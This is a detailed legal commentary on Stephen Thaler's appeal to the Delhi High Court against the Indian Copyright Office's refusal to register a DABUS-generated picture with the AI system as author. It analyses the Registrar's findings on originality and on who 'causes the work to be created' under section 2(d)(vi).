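# Can an AI system be an author in India? Stephen Thaler's appeal to the Delhi High Court

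## The appeal, the picture and the Indian law on authors

*Stephen Thaler v. Registrar of Copyrights*, a pending appeal in the Delhi High Court, concerns whether an artificial intelligence system can be the author of a picture under India's Copyright Act, 1957 (the Act). Thaler, an American computer scientist, built a system of linked neural networks that he calls DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience). He says that DABUS made a picture titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" on its own, and he applied to register it in India with DABUS as author and himself as owner. The Registrar of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office and decides such applications, refused. Thaler is appealing against that refusal, the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), dated 31 August 2026 (the order).

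On 26 November 2026 Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav issued notice on the appeal and listed it for March 2027, as Thyagarajan reported in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*. By issuing notice, the judge asked the other side, the Registrar, to respond. Kaurav has not ruled on whether software can be an author, or found that the question is close.

### Four years to a decision

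According to the Registrar, the application arrived on 3 May 2022. The form described the picture as an artistic work that Thaler first published in the United States in 2016. It listed DABUS as the author and gave Thaler's address in St. Charles, Missouri, as the author's address.

The Office took almost fifteen months to object. On 31 July 2023 it sent a discrepancy letter, a notice that something in the application needed correcting. It took the view that an author must be a person known to the law, either a natural person (a human being) or a juristic person (an entity, such as a company, that can hold legal rights and duties). Thaler had not shown that DABUS was either, so the Office asked him who was legally entitled to appear as author. He replied on 25 August. According to ThePrint's *AI-generated art covered by India's copyright law?* (2026), he said that the system had generated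 the picture autonomously and that section 2(d)(vi), the Act's clause on computer-generated works, squarely covered it.

The case stalled after the Office set a hearing for 5 March 2024. Thaler was travelling and asked for ten more days, but the Office did not set a new date. After two years he petitioned the High Court to make the Registrar decide. When Justice Tushar Rao Gedela took up the petition on 9 April 2026, the government's lawyer handed over a hearing notice dated the day before. Gedela's order, the Delhi High Court's *Dr. Stephen L. Thaler versus Union of India & Anr* (2026), closed the petition and directed the Registrar to finish, "preferably" within eight weeks of 27 April. The wording was soft (Gedela thought it appropriate "to request" speed), and the Registrar took eighteen weeks.

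The two official records differ slightly. Thaler told the High Court that he had filed on 29 March 2022, and the hearing set for 27 April took place on 29 April, according to the Registrar. The Registrar's history of the case also omits the missed hearing of 2024, going from Thaler's reply of August 2023 to the notice of April 2026. These details seem unlikely to affect the appeal, but they explain why a form filed in 2022 produced a ruling only in 2026.

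The Registrar held three hearings, on 29 April, 25 May and 24 June. On 7 May, the Office widened its objections. The 2023 letter had been about authorship, but the Office now also doubted that the picture was original and that Thaler could own it. It added a scientific argument that a neural network only completes statistical patterns, without consciousness or aesthetic judgment. On 13 May, the Registrar appointed Senior Advocate Rajeshwari Hariharan as amicus curiae, an independent lawyer who assists the decision-maker. Hariharan acted without a fee.

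Five further questions followed on 12 June. The first was whether DABUS had come into existence by itself, designed its own architecture, written its own source code and trained itself on artwork with no human involved. If not, Thaler was to name the people responsible, who would then be candidates for author.

Registrar Unnat P. Pandit signed the order. Ankit Sahni leads for Thaler, with Chirag Ahluwalia, Aman Sinha and Goldie Dhama. Thyagarajan, in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*, also lists Ryan Abbott, of the firm Brown, Neri, Smith & Khan, who appeared before the Registrar as Thaler's authorised representative.

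In 2020, Sahni obtained an Indian registration for an artwork called "Suryast" that named his AI system, Raghav, as his co-author, according to ThePrint's *If AI creates, who is the author?* (2026). The Office later sent a withdrawal notice in which it asked about Raghav's legal status. The registration is weak support for Thaler because the Office questioned it and because the artwork also had a human co-author, to whom the rights could attach.

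Thaler holds a doctorate in physics and runs the company Imagination Engines. The Indian copyright case is one of many he has brought over DABUS. Another, a patent appeal, is before the same court, as Thyagarajan reported in *Can AI be considered inventor under patent law?*. The American authorities have refused to register the same picture because it has no human author.

Pandit held on 31 August that the picture is original enough for copyright, that DABUS cannot be entered as its author, and that Thaler is the person who caused it to be created. He rejected the application but left Thaler free to pursue any remedy the law allows with the author correctly identified.

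### How Thaler says DABUS made the picture

Pandit never says what the picture shows. He mentions only its forms, colours, tonal variations and composition, at paragraph 45. Bar and Bench, an Indian legal news site, calls it surreal. Its quality does not matter for the purposes of the Act, because the definition of an artistic work in India Code's *The Copyright Act, 1957* (1957), the government's online text of the statute, includes paintings and drawings "whether or not any such work possesses artistic quality".

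How the picture came about matters a great deal more, and here the account is Thaler's own. Pandit sets it out at paragraphs 13 to 20 and decides the case on it, without any outside examination of the system. DABUS consists of several neural networks, programs built from many simple connected units that adjust as examples pass through them. Thaler describes six stages, which Pandit lists at paragraph 16:

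1. **Training.** The networks process sets of images and of language until they have picked up the recurring patterns in each.
2. **Association formation.** The system links the visual material to words and concepts, so that a feature of a photograph, say, comes to go with a particular term.
3. **Perturbation.** The system's internal activation states (roughly, how strongly its units are firing at a given moment) vary in a controlled way. Different variations lead along different chains of association, and each chain is a candidate.
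4. **Monitoring and detection.** Internal mechanisms pick out the chains that are "significant or emerging".
5. **Stabilisation and reinforcement.** Once a chain reaches a threshold level of activation, the system strengthens it so that it persists.
6. **Output generation.** An output module converts the stabilised pattern into something outside the system, in this case the finished image.

The stages run in repeated cycles. Thaler says that nobody intervened in real time when the output emerged and that nobody typed a text prompt, which makes DABUS different from the image generators most people have used.

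Thaler conceived, built and configured DABUS, then supplied it with photographs he had taken, thesaurus entries he had curated, and English sentences. He also wrote brief descriptions connecting the pictures with the words. He accepts all this and calls his contribution "antecedent", meaning that he created the conditions in which DABUS did the generating.

The fourth stage deserved more attention because it is where something is chosen, and choosing is a large part of what an artist does, as does a person who keeps one image out of twenty from a commercial generator. But the description at paragraph 16 does not explain what makes a chain of associations significant, how many candidates there were, or who set the threshold in the fifth stage. If Thaler wrote those rules, he did some of the choosing indirectly, but he did less of it if they emerged from training. The High Court will also lack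 this information unless Thaler provides it.

### Section 2(d), clause by clause

The Act has no single test of authorship. Section 2(d) gives a separate answer for each kind of work:

| Clause | Kind of work | Who the author is, in the Act's words |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | Literary and dramatic works | "the author of the work" |
| (ii) | Musical works | "the composer" |
| (iii) | Artistic works, photographs excepted | "the artist" |
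| (iv) | Photographs | "the person taking the photograph" |
| (v) | Films and sound recordings | "the producer" |
| (vi) | Computer-generated works of a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic kind | "the person who causes the work to be created" |

The first clause is circular, so the courts have to work out what a literary author is. The last two clauses are newer than the rest and took their present form from a 1994 amendment, in force from 10 May 1995, about two decades before Thaler published the picture. Section 2 does not define "computer-generated", but that does not matter in this case because Thaler and the amicus both place the picture under clause (vi).

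That agreement narrows the dispute to whether DABUS is "the person who causes the work to be created" under clause (vi). Thaler needs DABUS to fit that whole phrase. Had the picture fallen under clause (iii), the question would have been who "the artist" was. The word "person" also appears in clause (iv) and in section 2(uu), which defines the word "producer" used in clause (v). A film producer can be a company, and Thaler bases one of his arguments on that.

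The definitions in section 2 apply "unless the context otherwise requires", so a court may read "author" in light of the many provisions that use the word.

### What registration would give Thaler

The case involves four distinct ideas. *Originality* concerns the work. Under section 13, copyright exists in literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works only if they are original, so a mere copy is not protected, whoever made it. *Authorship* concerns the link between the work and somebody in particular. Besides credit, it affects how long copyright lasts. Under section 22, copyright in a work published in the author's lifetime lasts until sixty years after the author's death, counted from the start of the following calendar year.

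The *owner* of copyright in a picture can stop others from reproducing it, issuing copies, communicating it to the public, putting it in a film or adapting it, and can license them to do so. Section 17 makes the author the first owner unless an exception applies. The most common exception is employment, where the employer is usually the first owner. An author can also sell the copyright and remain the author, so a work can properly have different names under "author" and "owner".

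*Registration* is the entry of these facts in a public register, and copyright does not depend on it. IP India, the government's intellectual property office, tells applicants that acquiring copyright "is automatic" and needs no formality, so the right arises when the work is created. Section 45 is consistent with this, since it provides that an author, publisher, owner or other interested person "may" apply. Any Indian copyright in the picture has therefore existed since the picture was created, and Pandit's refusal did not remove it.

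Section 13(2) generally limits copyright in published works to those first published in India or written by Indian citizens, and Thaler's picture is neither. But under section 40, the government can by order extend the Act to works first published in other countries. None of the objections that Pandit sets out concerned the picture's foreign origin, and Thaler's lawyers told ThePrint that foreign nationals face no bar.

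Under section 48, the register is prima facie evidence of the particulars in it, so a court will take an entry as correct until somebody proves otherwise. Certified copies of an entry are admissible in every court without further proof or production of the original. Someone suing over a copied picture can therefore submit the certificate and leave the other side to disprove it. The Registrar also has a reason to care about accuracy, because an entry naming DABUS as author would be evidence, in any Indian court, that DABUS was the author.

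Pandit offered Thaler a simple way to protect the picture. He records at paragraph 10 that, at the hearing of 24 June, he gave Thaler the opportunity to amend the form and name himself as author under section 2(d)(vi). Thaler had already received a similar invitation in the letter of July 2023. Pandit explains at paragraph 166 that if Thaler were the author, section 17 would ordinarily make him the first owner too, which would remove the mismatch between the two columns.

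Thaler declined and offered instead to be named as author if the Office also officially recognised DABUS as the generator of the picture. Pandit treated this as a conditional request, which could not correct the form, and the form still named DABUS.

Thaler says he wants the register to be accurate. He argued that an entry with only his name would suggest that he had made the artistic expression himself, and that a human being would take full credit for a picture he did not directly create and perhaps lacked the skill to make. Ahluwalia told ThePrint more bluntly in April that the purpose of the litigation was "the recognition of AI as an author". Thaler could have obtained control over copies of this picture, or nearly so, but he turned it down because he wanted the AI named as an author. Pandit answered, at paragraph 190, that he could not register particulars he had found to be legally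 inconsistent, and could not compel Thaler to seek registration on a basis that Thaler had refused.

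## Is a picture composed by software an original work?

Section 13 protects only original works, so originality has to be decided before authorship. If the picture is not original, nobody has copyright in it in India, whoever its author is. Pandit took this question first and answered it in Thaler's favour. It is the only question Thaler won outright, though the reasoning is weaker than the result suggests.

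The Act does not define "original". Pandit took the meaning from an English case about examination papers and an Indian one about law reports.

### Examination papers and law reports

The English case, *University of London Press Ltd v University Tutorial Press Ltd*, dates from 1916. The University of London had assigned the copyright in its matriculation papers to one publisher, and a rival reprinted some of them. Mr Justice Peterson held that an original work need not be inventive or novel in form, but it must not be a copy and "should originate from the author". (Pandit's quotation has "innovative" where Peterson said "inventive", but the difference does not affect the point.) Two of the examiners, Lodge and Jackson, proved that they had thought out their questions and worked from their own notes. Peterson accepted this as enough, even though they had drawn on knowledge common to all mathematicians.

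Peterson also treated originality and title as separate questions. According to CIPIL, Cambridge University's intellectual property law centre, the claim succeeded for the papers by Lodge and Jackson, who had joined the suit, but failed for others because the publisher had no title to them. A claimant could therefore lose even when the paper was original, which is roughly what happened to Thaler.

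The Indian case is the Supreme Court of India's *Eastern Book Company & Ors. v. D.B. Modak & Anr* (2007), usually called *Modak* and cited by its 2008 law report. Eastern Book Company publishes *Supreme Court Cases*, a law report series begun in 1969. Its staff obtain judgments from the court's registry, add citations, correct small mistakes, number paragraphs and write headnotes, which are short summaries. Two software companies were selling judgments on CD-ROM, and Eastern Book accused them of copying its edited text wholesale. It claimed copyright in the edited version because of the skill, labour and capital it had put into it, but not in the raw judgments, which anyone may publish.

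Justice P.P. Naolekar, writing for a bench of two, did not accept that effort was enough. He went through the additions and separated them:

| What Eastern Book added | Copyright? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extra citations, full case names, missing section numbers, corrected spelling and punctuation | No | The skill and judgment involved were trivial |
| New paragraph breaks and internal paragraph numbers | Yes | The editor had to understand the whole judgment to place them |
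| Labels showing which judges concurred or dissented | Yes | The editor had to read every opinion and compare them |

The headnotes were no longer in dispute because the software companies had already conceded them. The remaining material had to show a "minimal degree of creativity". The paragraphing met this standard because it required "careful consideration, discernment and choice", but the cross-references did not, although they took considerable work.

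Naolekar borrowed much of this from the Supreme Court of Canada's *CCH c. Barreau du Haut-Canada* (2004), a dispute over photocopies in a law library. The Canadian court required skill and judgment. Skill meant using "one's knowledge, developed aptitude or practised ability", and judgment meant using one's discernment, or evaluating by comparing possible options. The court added that exercising them "will necessarily involve intellectual effort". Changing the font of a document would not be enough.

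*Modak* is an awkward precedent for a ruling about a picture. Soon after the judgment, *Are Indian Court Judgments Copyrightable?* (2008), a post on the Indian law blog SpicyIP, argued that the judges had endorsed a Canadian test that does not require creativity and then, a few paragraphs later, required a minimal amount of it. Naolekar also wrote, at paragraph 38, that the decision "would be confined to the judgments of the courts". Pandit does not mention that restriction, and nobody asked him to, because the Copyright Office, Thaler and Hariharan all treated *Modak* as the general test.

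### The objection and the replies

In its letter of 7 May, the Indian Copyright Office cited *Modak* as requiring a minimum degree of creativity "arising from human intellectual effort". It asked Thaler to show how a neural network's statistical pattern recognition could meet that standard, since he had admitted that the picture involved no human aesthetic judgment or conscious intention.

The Office added the word "human". In the paragraphs where he sets out and applies the test, Naolekar writes of an author's skill, judgment and "brain work", but the case before him involved only human editors, so he had no reason to consider a machine. *Modak* therefore does not expressly rule out Thaler's picture, but it does not approve anything like it either.

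Thaler made the first of those points in reply. He also argued from section 2(d)(vi) that the Act expressly recognises computer-generated works, so requiring direct human aesthetic judgment in the final expression would be inconsistent with that and would leave the clause with little effect. He proposed a three-part test: whether the picture was independently generated, whether it was copied, and whether it had a minimum of expressive creativity.

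Hariharan agreed with him on this issue, though she opposed him on authorship. She argued that originality and authorship are separate questions, so DABUS's lack of legal status could not make the picture unoriginal. She pointed to the picture's arrangement of colours, forms and tones, which nobody had shown to be a reproduction or the inevitable result of a simple command. She also said that DABUS does more than reproduce an image it was given, because it generates a range of possible outputs and evaluates them.

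The applicant and the amicus both favoured originality, so the case against it appeared only in the Office's own letter. Pandit records no submission supporting that case.

### What Pandit decided, and on what evidence

Pandit's statement of the test changes between paragraphs 41 and 43 of the order. In paragraph 41, the expression must "originate independently from the author" and display some non-trivial skill, judgment and creative effort. In paragraph 43, he asks whether "the resulting expression" was independently generated and is more than commonplace, inevitable or mechanically predetermined. He applies the second version, which can be answered largely by looking at the picture, while the first is about what an author did.

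He found that the picture has a particular arrangement of visual elements, that Thaler did not give DABUS the image in its final form, and that the result was not a predetermined copy of anything in the training material. He dealt with the scientific objection at paragraph 49, reasoning that statistical processing and pattern recognition describe how the system produced the picture but do not necessarily show whether it is copied or commonplace. This is a good but incomplete answer. A description of lenses and sensors would not settle whether a photograph was original, but the Office had also objected that no person exercised any aesthetic judgment, which a photographer normally does.

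Pandit made this finding "for the limited purpose of the present registration proceedings" and confined it to the material before him. On copying, he said only that the picture "is not shown" to reproduce an identified earlier work and that no clear material proved that it did. Intepat's *DABUS Denied Copyright Authorship in India*, a law firm's commentary, reads this as reflecting the record, not as an affirmative finding of independent creation. That is right about copying, but it slightly understates paragraph 50, where Pandit finds "sufficient independently generated expressive character". He also declined, at paragraph 23, to rule on every form of AI-assisted work. The headline on Thyagarajan's August report, that AI-generated work can get copyright, is broader than anything Pandit needed to decide.

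Thaler supplied the evidence about copying. *Originality Without Authorship*, a SpicyIP article by Nanda and Subramanian, reproduces the picture with a caption that describes railway tracks leading through a stone archway surrounded by dense greenery. The evidence leaves open whether any of the photographs that Thaler took and gave to DABUS showed those tracks and that arch, and Pandit does not mention any comparison between the picture and the photographs. If one did, Thaler would be the author of that photograph under the Act's ordinary rule for photographs, and the question would be what DABUS had added to it. That is close to the question in *Modak*, where Naolekar looked for some quality in the edited judgment that the raw one lacked.

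### Whose skill and judgment?

Peterson's phrase "from the author" is hard to apply to any work whose author is still in dispute. In 1916 the examiners could prove how they had written their papers. Pandit found the picture original at paragraph 48 but did not decide who had caused it to be created until paragraph 107.

Pandit tries to deal with this at paragraphs 46 and 47 by reading sections 13 and 2(d)(vi) together. He explains that section 13 is about the expressive character of the finished work, while section 2(d)(vi) identifies the person to whom the law attributes it. In his view, it would be wrong either to treat the computer as "the legal bearer of creativity" or to insist that the legal author chose every expressive element by hand. Looking at the process as a whole, he says that the absence of human intervention at the last stage does not by itself defeat originality if a legally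 recognised person supplies and curates the inputs, configures and starts a non-trivial generative process, and so brings an independent expressive work into existence.

On that reasoning the picture originates from an author, Thaler, because section 2(d)(vi) attributes it to him. The reasoning is coherent, but it gives up some of the separation Hariharan had urged, because originality at paragraph 47 depends on somebody having done the sort of things Thaler did. If a system had gathered its own material and started itself, paragraph 47 would give no reason to call its output original.

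Thaler needs the picture to be original, but Pandit's explanation relies on a person who curated the inputs and started the process. Relying on paragraph 47 therefore makes Thaler begin to look like the author, and the paragraph supports his case less the more he stresses DABUS's independence.

*Modak*'s requirement of skill and judgment is harder to satisfy. Thaler exercised both when he built DABUS, took the photographs and curated the words, but by his own account he did not choose the picture's colours, shapes or composition. Eastern Book's editors also had expertise, and Naolekar still denied them copyright where their effort produced only trivial changes to the text. By the same logic, skill used on the inputs should count only if it shows in the picture, and Pandit does not find that it does.

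It is unclear whether DABUS could have supplied the judgment, which the Canadian definition describes in terms of comparing possible options. On Thaler's description, DABUS generates many candidate associations and strengthens those that reach a threshold, which is a kind of selection. But responding to a threshold does not by itself show "intellectual effort", since a thermostat does that too.

Nanda and Subramanian approve of Pandit's decision to consider originality, authorship and ownership separately, whereas the American courts let the lack of a human author decide the matter. But they ask, without answering, whether *Modak*'s language of selection and discernment can meaningfully describe a computational process or whether it presupposes human judgment. As they read it, DABUS's process relies on random variation without cognitive judgment. They also warn that a network's opacity is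 not evidence of a creative agent, even when an observer who knows its inputs and architecture cannot explain why one internal pattern emerged and another did not.

Pandit focuses on the resulting expression, which is an easier test for an official to apply, since he can look at a picture but has little means of inspecting a neural network. Pandit presents this as an application of *Modak*, but it departs from that judgment. In *Modak*, Naolekar protected an editor's paragraph breaks because of the reading and understanding that went into them. A language model can now divide a judgment into paragraphs in seconds, and its breaks might match a skilled editor's exactly. If only the finished text matters, the two versions have the same claim to originality.

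A better defence of his conclusion is the argument from section 2(d)(vi), which Thaler and Hariharan both made and Pandit does not really develop. A person who makes the expressive choices and uses a computer as a tool would already be an artist, a composer or a literary author under the other clauses. A separate clause for computer-generated works is therefore needed only if some of those works lack an author of the usual kind. If section 13 were read to exclude all such works, the clause would cover almost nothing.

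That argument is strong but not conclusive. Section 2(d)(vi) identifies the author of a computer-generated work but does not declare the work original. The Act also leaves "computer-generated" undefined, so Parliament may have intended the clause in 1994 only to settle who the author is when a person makes a work with the help of a computer. On that reading, the clause still has a purpose even if section 13 requires human skill and judgment in every case.

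### Could the High Court reopen the finding?

The High Court could probably revisit the Registrar's finding that the picture is original, although nobody seems to have asked it to. Thyagarajan's report of the November hearing mentions the finding but no challenge to it. Thaler has no reason to challenge a ruling in his favour, and the Registrar, as respondent, would have to argue against his own conclusion.

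Under the ordinary rules for civil appeals in India, a respondent may defend the outcome by arguing that an issue should have been decided in its favour, without filing its own appeal. If the same rule applies to appeals from the Registrar's decisions, his lawyers could revive the objection of 7 May. Kaurav might also raise the point himself, because the meaning of "original" is a question of law that the parties cannot settle by agreement. Fairness would require him to let Thaler respond. The court's earlier decision in *Navigators Logistics*, discussed below, would be an obvious starting point.

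A ruling that originality requires human judgment in the final expression would be much worse for Thaler than the order he is appealing against. The appeal would fail before the court considered DABUS's status. His fallback would fail too, because a corrected form naming him as author would still describe a picture with no copyright, and there would be no entry to which a remark crediting DABUS could be added. The ruling would also mean that people in India had always been free to copy the picture. Others who rely on software to make the final expressive choices would have reason to worry about the copyright in their own works.

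Kaurav could instead hold that the record contains too little evidence to support the finding. Thaler could then return with the training photographs and a proper account of how DABUS chose among its candidates. Or Kaurav could decide the appeal on section 2(d)(vi) and assume, without deciding, that the picture is original, because Pandit's rejection of the application does not depend on the finding.

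## Who "causes the work to be created"?

Thaler and the Registrar agree that section 2(d)(vi) governs the picture, so its author is "the person who causes the work to be created". They disagree about who that is. Thaler says it is DABUS, because DABUS settled what the picture looks like. Pandit held that it is Thaler, who built the system, gave it its material and set it going. Thaler would also have to show that software can be a "person", but Pandit thought that his finding on causation made that question academic (paragraph 128). Thaler therefore has to overturn the causation finding first.

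Thyagarajan's report of the November hearing does not give the grounds of appeal, so the best guide to Thaler's case is his argument before the Registrar.

### "Upstream" and "immediate" causes

Thaler treats causation as a question of fact. In his view, it does not matter whether a human drew or composed the picture, only who or what brought about its final form. On his account, he was the "upstream" cause because he conceived, built, configured and trained DABUS. DABUS was the "immediate and operative" cause because it formed the associations, produced the candidates, stabilised one of them and turned it into an image. What happened inside DABUS explains why any particular patch of colour is in the picture, and Thaler says he made no decision about it.

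He also repeats his argument from the originality dispute, that requiring human involvement in the final expression would defeat the purpose of clause (vi). That argument is insufficient here because Pandit did not require Thaler to have executed anything, and the clause still serves its purpose if the author is the human being behind the machine.

Thaler's argument about credit is better. He says that if the register names only him, people will treat an AI system's output as equal to work that took human artistic skill, which will dilute the idea of authorship. He therefore presents naming DABUS as a protection for human artists, and asks only for attribution, not rights for the system. One reply is that "author" in section 2(d)(vi) is a legal label, which no more implies that Thaler composed the picture than calling a producer the author of a film implies that he held the camera. But someone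 who looks up the entry may not know which clause he was named under, and many people would assume that he made the picture.

A comparison with a human painter shows how strong Thaler's case can be. Suppose he had given a painter his photographs, word lists and descriptions and let her paint whatever they suggested. She would be "the artist" under clause (iii), however carefully he had chosen the material and even if he had taught her to paint. Thaler can argue that he stood in the same relation to DABUS. Anyone who says the painter is the author of her picture but Thaler is the author of DABUS's needs a reason other than who decided how the picture looked.

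The statutory wording is a harder problem for Thaler. To cause something "to be created" ordinarily means to get it done through somebody or something else. A client who causes a house to be built usually has others build it. If Parliament had meant whoever creates the work, "the person who creates the work" would have been shorter and more natural. On Thaler's reading, DABUS created the picture and also caused itself to create it. Hariharan came close to this point when she distinguished causing a work to be created from merely causing the immediate output to be generated. So did Pandit at paragraph 91, where he says that the generator and the person who causes the work "need not be the same". Neither argued from the grammar, although that is probably the best answer to Thaler.

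Thaler has also described his own role in nearly the same words as the statute. To show that he owned the copyright, he argued that he had "caused DABUS to generate outputs" (Pandit, paragraph 143) and that the picture came into existence at his instance and through his arrangements. The Registrar's lawyers will probably quote that.

### Pandit's answer

In paragraphs 80 to 92 of the Indian Copyright Office's order, Pandit first describes section 2(d) as a scheme that assigns authorship of each kind of work to a person Parliament has chosen. Under this scheme, authorship does not go to whoever performs the last step. He gives the example of a book, whose manuscript passes through researchers, editors, proofreaders, typists and printers. None of them becomes its author, although some come much closer to the final product than the writer does. He says the same of a play's director, actors and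 designers.

The conclusion is sound, but the examples do not support it well. Editors and printers work on expression that a writer has already produced, and Pandit describes the writer, at paragraph 84, as the one who "conceived and expressed" the work. Here the expression came last, from the machine. A closer comparison would be a ghostwriter who produces a whole book from a client's notes, and the ghostwriter would ordinarily be the author. Films would have been a better example for Pandit, because the Act makes the producer the author even though other people shape what appears on the screen.

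Pandit next argues that causation under the clause is a legal question. At paragraph 91 he says the inquiry is "necessarily causal" but concerns "legally attributable causation", not merely the last computational act. He warns at paragraph 92 that Thaler's approach would turn an allocation of authorship into a factual enquiry into the mechanics of creation. That warning goes too far, because Pandit cannot apply the clause without finding out who did what, as he does at paragraph 107. He can fairly object, however, to the idea that the last step always decides the matter.

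The dictionary definitions of "cause" that he then quotes do not help much, because they cover a person *or thing* that makes something happen and so fit Thaler and DABUS equally well. From them he concludes, at paragraph 97, that the emphasis is on "responsibility for the work's origination", although none of them mentions responsibility.

Pandit never explains what makes causation "legally attributable", but could have drawn on negligence and criminal law. Courts in those areas often treat another person's free and deliberate act as breaking the chain between an earlier act and its result. They do not usually treat the operation of a machine that way, even when nobody could have predicted exactly what it would do. On that approach, the painter's choices displace Thaler as the cause of her painting, but DABUS's internal processes do not displace him as the cause of this picture. This is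 a respectable answer to the painter comparison, but it makes the result depend on what kind of thing DABUS is, so the question of its status matters more than Pandit suggests.

Thaler's case centred on autonomy. In Pandit's view, set out at paragraphs 109 to 113, autonomy explains how the output came about but does not change who caused it. "Autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work", he writes. A system may run by itself once somebody has activated it, but somebody still chose its architecture, objectives, parameters and training methods. He records as admitted that DABUS did not design its architecture, set its own purpose, select its training method, supply its own inputs, or decide that the picture should be made and published.

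Against that he sets what Thaler did. Paragraph 107 lists six acts:

- He conceived and created the system.
- He configured its operation.
- He supplied photographs that he had taken himself.
- He curated the linguistic material.
- He wrote the descriptions that connected the photographs with the words.
- He initiated the process that led to this picture.

No other human being or company had done any of these things. Pandit held that, "taken cumulatively", they gave Thaler an "immediate nexus" with the picture and made him the person who caused it to be created.

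The list is subject to a condition Pandit sets earlier, at paragraph 98. He says that the inquiry must be "work-specific", and that owning, designing or developing a system does not make somebody the author of everything it produces. This limit is sensible, but short accounts of the order tend to omit it. Thyagarajan, for instance, reports that Thaler caused the artwork because he designed the system and determined its training methodology and inputs. If that were enough, the company behind a commercial image generator would have a claim to every picture its customers made.

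Applied strictly, the limit removes most of the acts on the list. The first two concern DABUS in general. The next three concern its training, and Thaler's account does not make clear whether he gathered that material for this picture or for a system that went on to make many. That leaves the sixth act, about which Pandit says least. Thaler typed no prompt, and he describes the neural modules as connecting and disconnecting continuously, so it is unclear what he did to initiate this picture. He may have started a fresh run, or left DABUS running and kept one of its products. Kaurav may want to know which, and Pandit does not say.

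Thaler's lawyers could also use two inconsistencies in this part of the order. Pandit criticises Thaler at paragraph 110 for assuming that a "causal" test applies, but at paragraph 114 he holds that the clause "adopts a causation-based standard". At paragraph 107 he relies on Thaler's "immediate nexus" with the picture, but at paragraph 108 he says that he cannot introduce categories such as "immediate cause" into the clause. Neither inconsistency is fatal. He seems to mean that causing a work differs from generating it, and that the Act does not rank causes by how late they come.

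### A portrait of Oscar Wilde and a consultant on *Malcolm X*

For help in identifying the right cause, Hariharan and then Pandit looked to two American judgments.

In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), the photographer Napoleon Sarony sued a company that had made lithographs from his portrait of Oscar Wilde. The company argued that a photograph had no author because it was a mechanical record of what was in front of the lens. The United States Supreme Court held that Sarony was the author because he had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. The court adopted phrases from English case law that describe the author as the "effective cause" of the picture, or the "inventive or master mind" behind it.

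*Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000) concerned Spike Lee's film *Malcolm X*. Jefri Aalmuhammed, a consultant on its Islamic content, had reviewed the script and suggested changes, some of which appeared in the film. He claimed to be a co-author. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit accepted that his contribution was substantial but held that it did not make him an author, because he had no control over the film as a whole and Lee could reject anything he suggested.

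Pandit takes from these cases the idea that the law credits the person behind a work rather than whoever executes it. At paragraph 106 he says that the cases arose under different statutes, do not bind him and do not supply the governing standard, and that his conclusion rests "exclusively" on section 2(d)(vi) and the facts. This caution is right, because American copyright law has nothing like that clause, according to a commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. But he is less cautious when he turns to the facts, which he puts under a heading about the "mastermind" test, and at paragraph 110 he faults DABUS for not being the mastermind.

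The cases also fit Thaler's situation badly. Sarony decided how Wilde would sit and where the light would fall, and Lee could accept or refuse every scene. By his own account, Thaler had no such power over the picture, or at least did not use it, so a court would have trouble finding that he played a role like Sarony's.

The American judges took the phrase "effective cause" from *Nottage v Jackson*, an 1883 English case about a group photograph of Australian cricketers. The owners of a photographic business had arranged for the picture, sent one of their men to take it, and claimed to be its authors. They lost because the author was the man who had positioned the players and formed the picture. Initiating the photograph had not made them its effective cause. Thaler could use the case to argue that he was not the effective cause of this picture either, though it would not follow that DABUS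 was.

### Initiator or controller?

Nanda and Subramanian make a related criticism. They argue that Pandit may have treated the "initiator" and the "mastermind" as interchangeable, although the cases he cites turn on creative control over the expressive elements of a work. The order gives them plenty of material, because Pandit describes the author differently in different places:

| Paragraph | How Pandit describes the author | Does Thaler fit, on his own account? |
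|---|---|---|
| 97 | The person responsible for the work coming into existence | Yes |
| 102 | The person who "exercised ultimate creative control over the work as a whole" | Doubtful |
| 105 | The person whose acts have a "sufficiently direct and substantial relationship" to the work's creation | Probably |
| 108 | The "initiator of the work" | Yes, if he started the run that produced it |
| 127 | The person who exercised "creative control" and made "proximate and material arrangements" | The arrangements, yes; the control is doubtful |

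Some of this can be explained. At paragraph 102 Pandit is describing American law, and at paragraph 105 he says that "creative control" and similar expressions are only "descriptive aids", not extra requirements. If he had stopped there, the order would be untidy but consistent. At paragraph 127, however, he says in his own words that the Indian clause requires creative control, and that it is not enough to find a human being "somewhere in the causal history of the work".

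An example shows why the difference matters. Farida, who runs an illustration studio, builds an image system, trains it on her own photographs of railway stations, sets it running without a prompt and goes on holiday. Her colleague Joseph, who had no part in that work, spends the next week going through several hundred candidates. He discards nearly all of them, adjusts the colour and composition settings, runs the promising ones again and stops when he has a picture he likes. He draws nothing and types no description. A magazine then wants to license the picture, and both Farida and Joseph claim to be its author.

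Farida is the author under paragraph 108 because she initiated the process. Joseph is the author under paragraph 102 because he had the final say over the picture. Paragraph 127 requires both control and arrangements. Joseph had only control and Farida made only the arrangements, although Joseph could argue that changing the settings was an arrangement too. They might be joint authors, since the Act recognises joint authorship where people collaborate and their contributions are not distinct, and in Indian statutes the singular ordinarily includes the plural. But Pandit says at paragraph 87 that Parliament gave authorship to "a single person", and he does not discuss how the clause would work with two. Because either or both of them could be the author, the magazine would be wise to get both signatures.

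Paragraph 127 seems hard to reconcile with the rest. Pandit asks there for "such" control and "such" arrangements that the work "can fairly be regarded" as caused by the person. That could mean that control is a matter of degree and can be exercised in advance, through the choice of material, parameters and rules. This reading fits paragraph 111, where he stresses that DABUS ran within limits that Thaler had set. But the rules of a system give only general control, because they limit everything it produces without deciding what any one picture will look like, and Pandit had said at paragraph 98 that developing a system is not enough.

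A better reason to drop the requirement is that clause (vi) is needed mainly for works without an author of the usual kind, and nobody has had much control over the final expression of those works. Joseph, who did have control, could fairly claim to be "the artist" under clause (iii). The more workable reading is therefore initiation together with acts specific to the work, which roughly combines paragraphs 98 and 108.

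Even that reading has a textual problem. Section 2(uu) defines the producer of a film or sound recording as the person who takes the "initiative and responsibility" for making it. Parliament did not use those words in clause (vi), yet Pandit's explanation of "causes" relies on responsibility at paragraph 97 and initiation at paragraph 108. At paragraph 121 he tells Thaler that each clause is self-contained and that nobody may apply one clause's criteria to another. Thaler can reply that Pandit himself applied the criteria for a producer to clause (vi).

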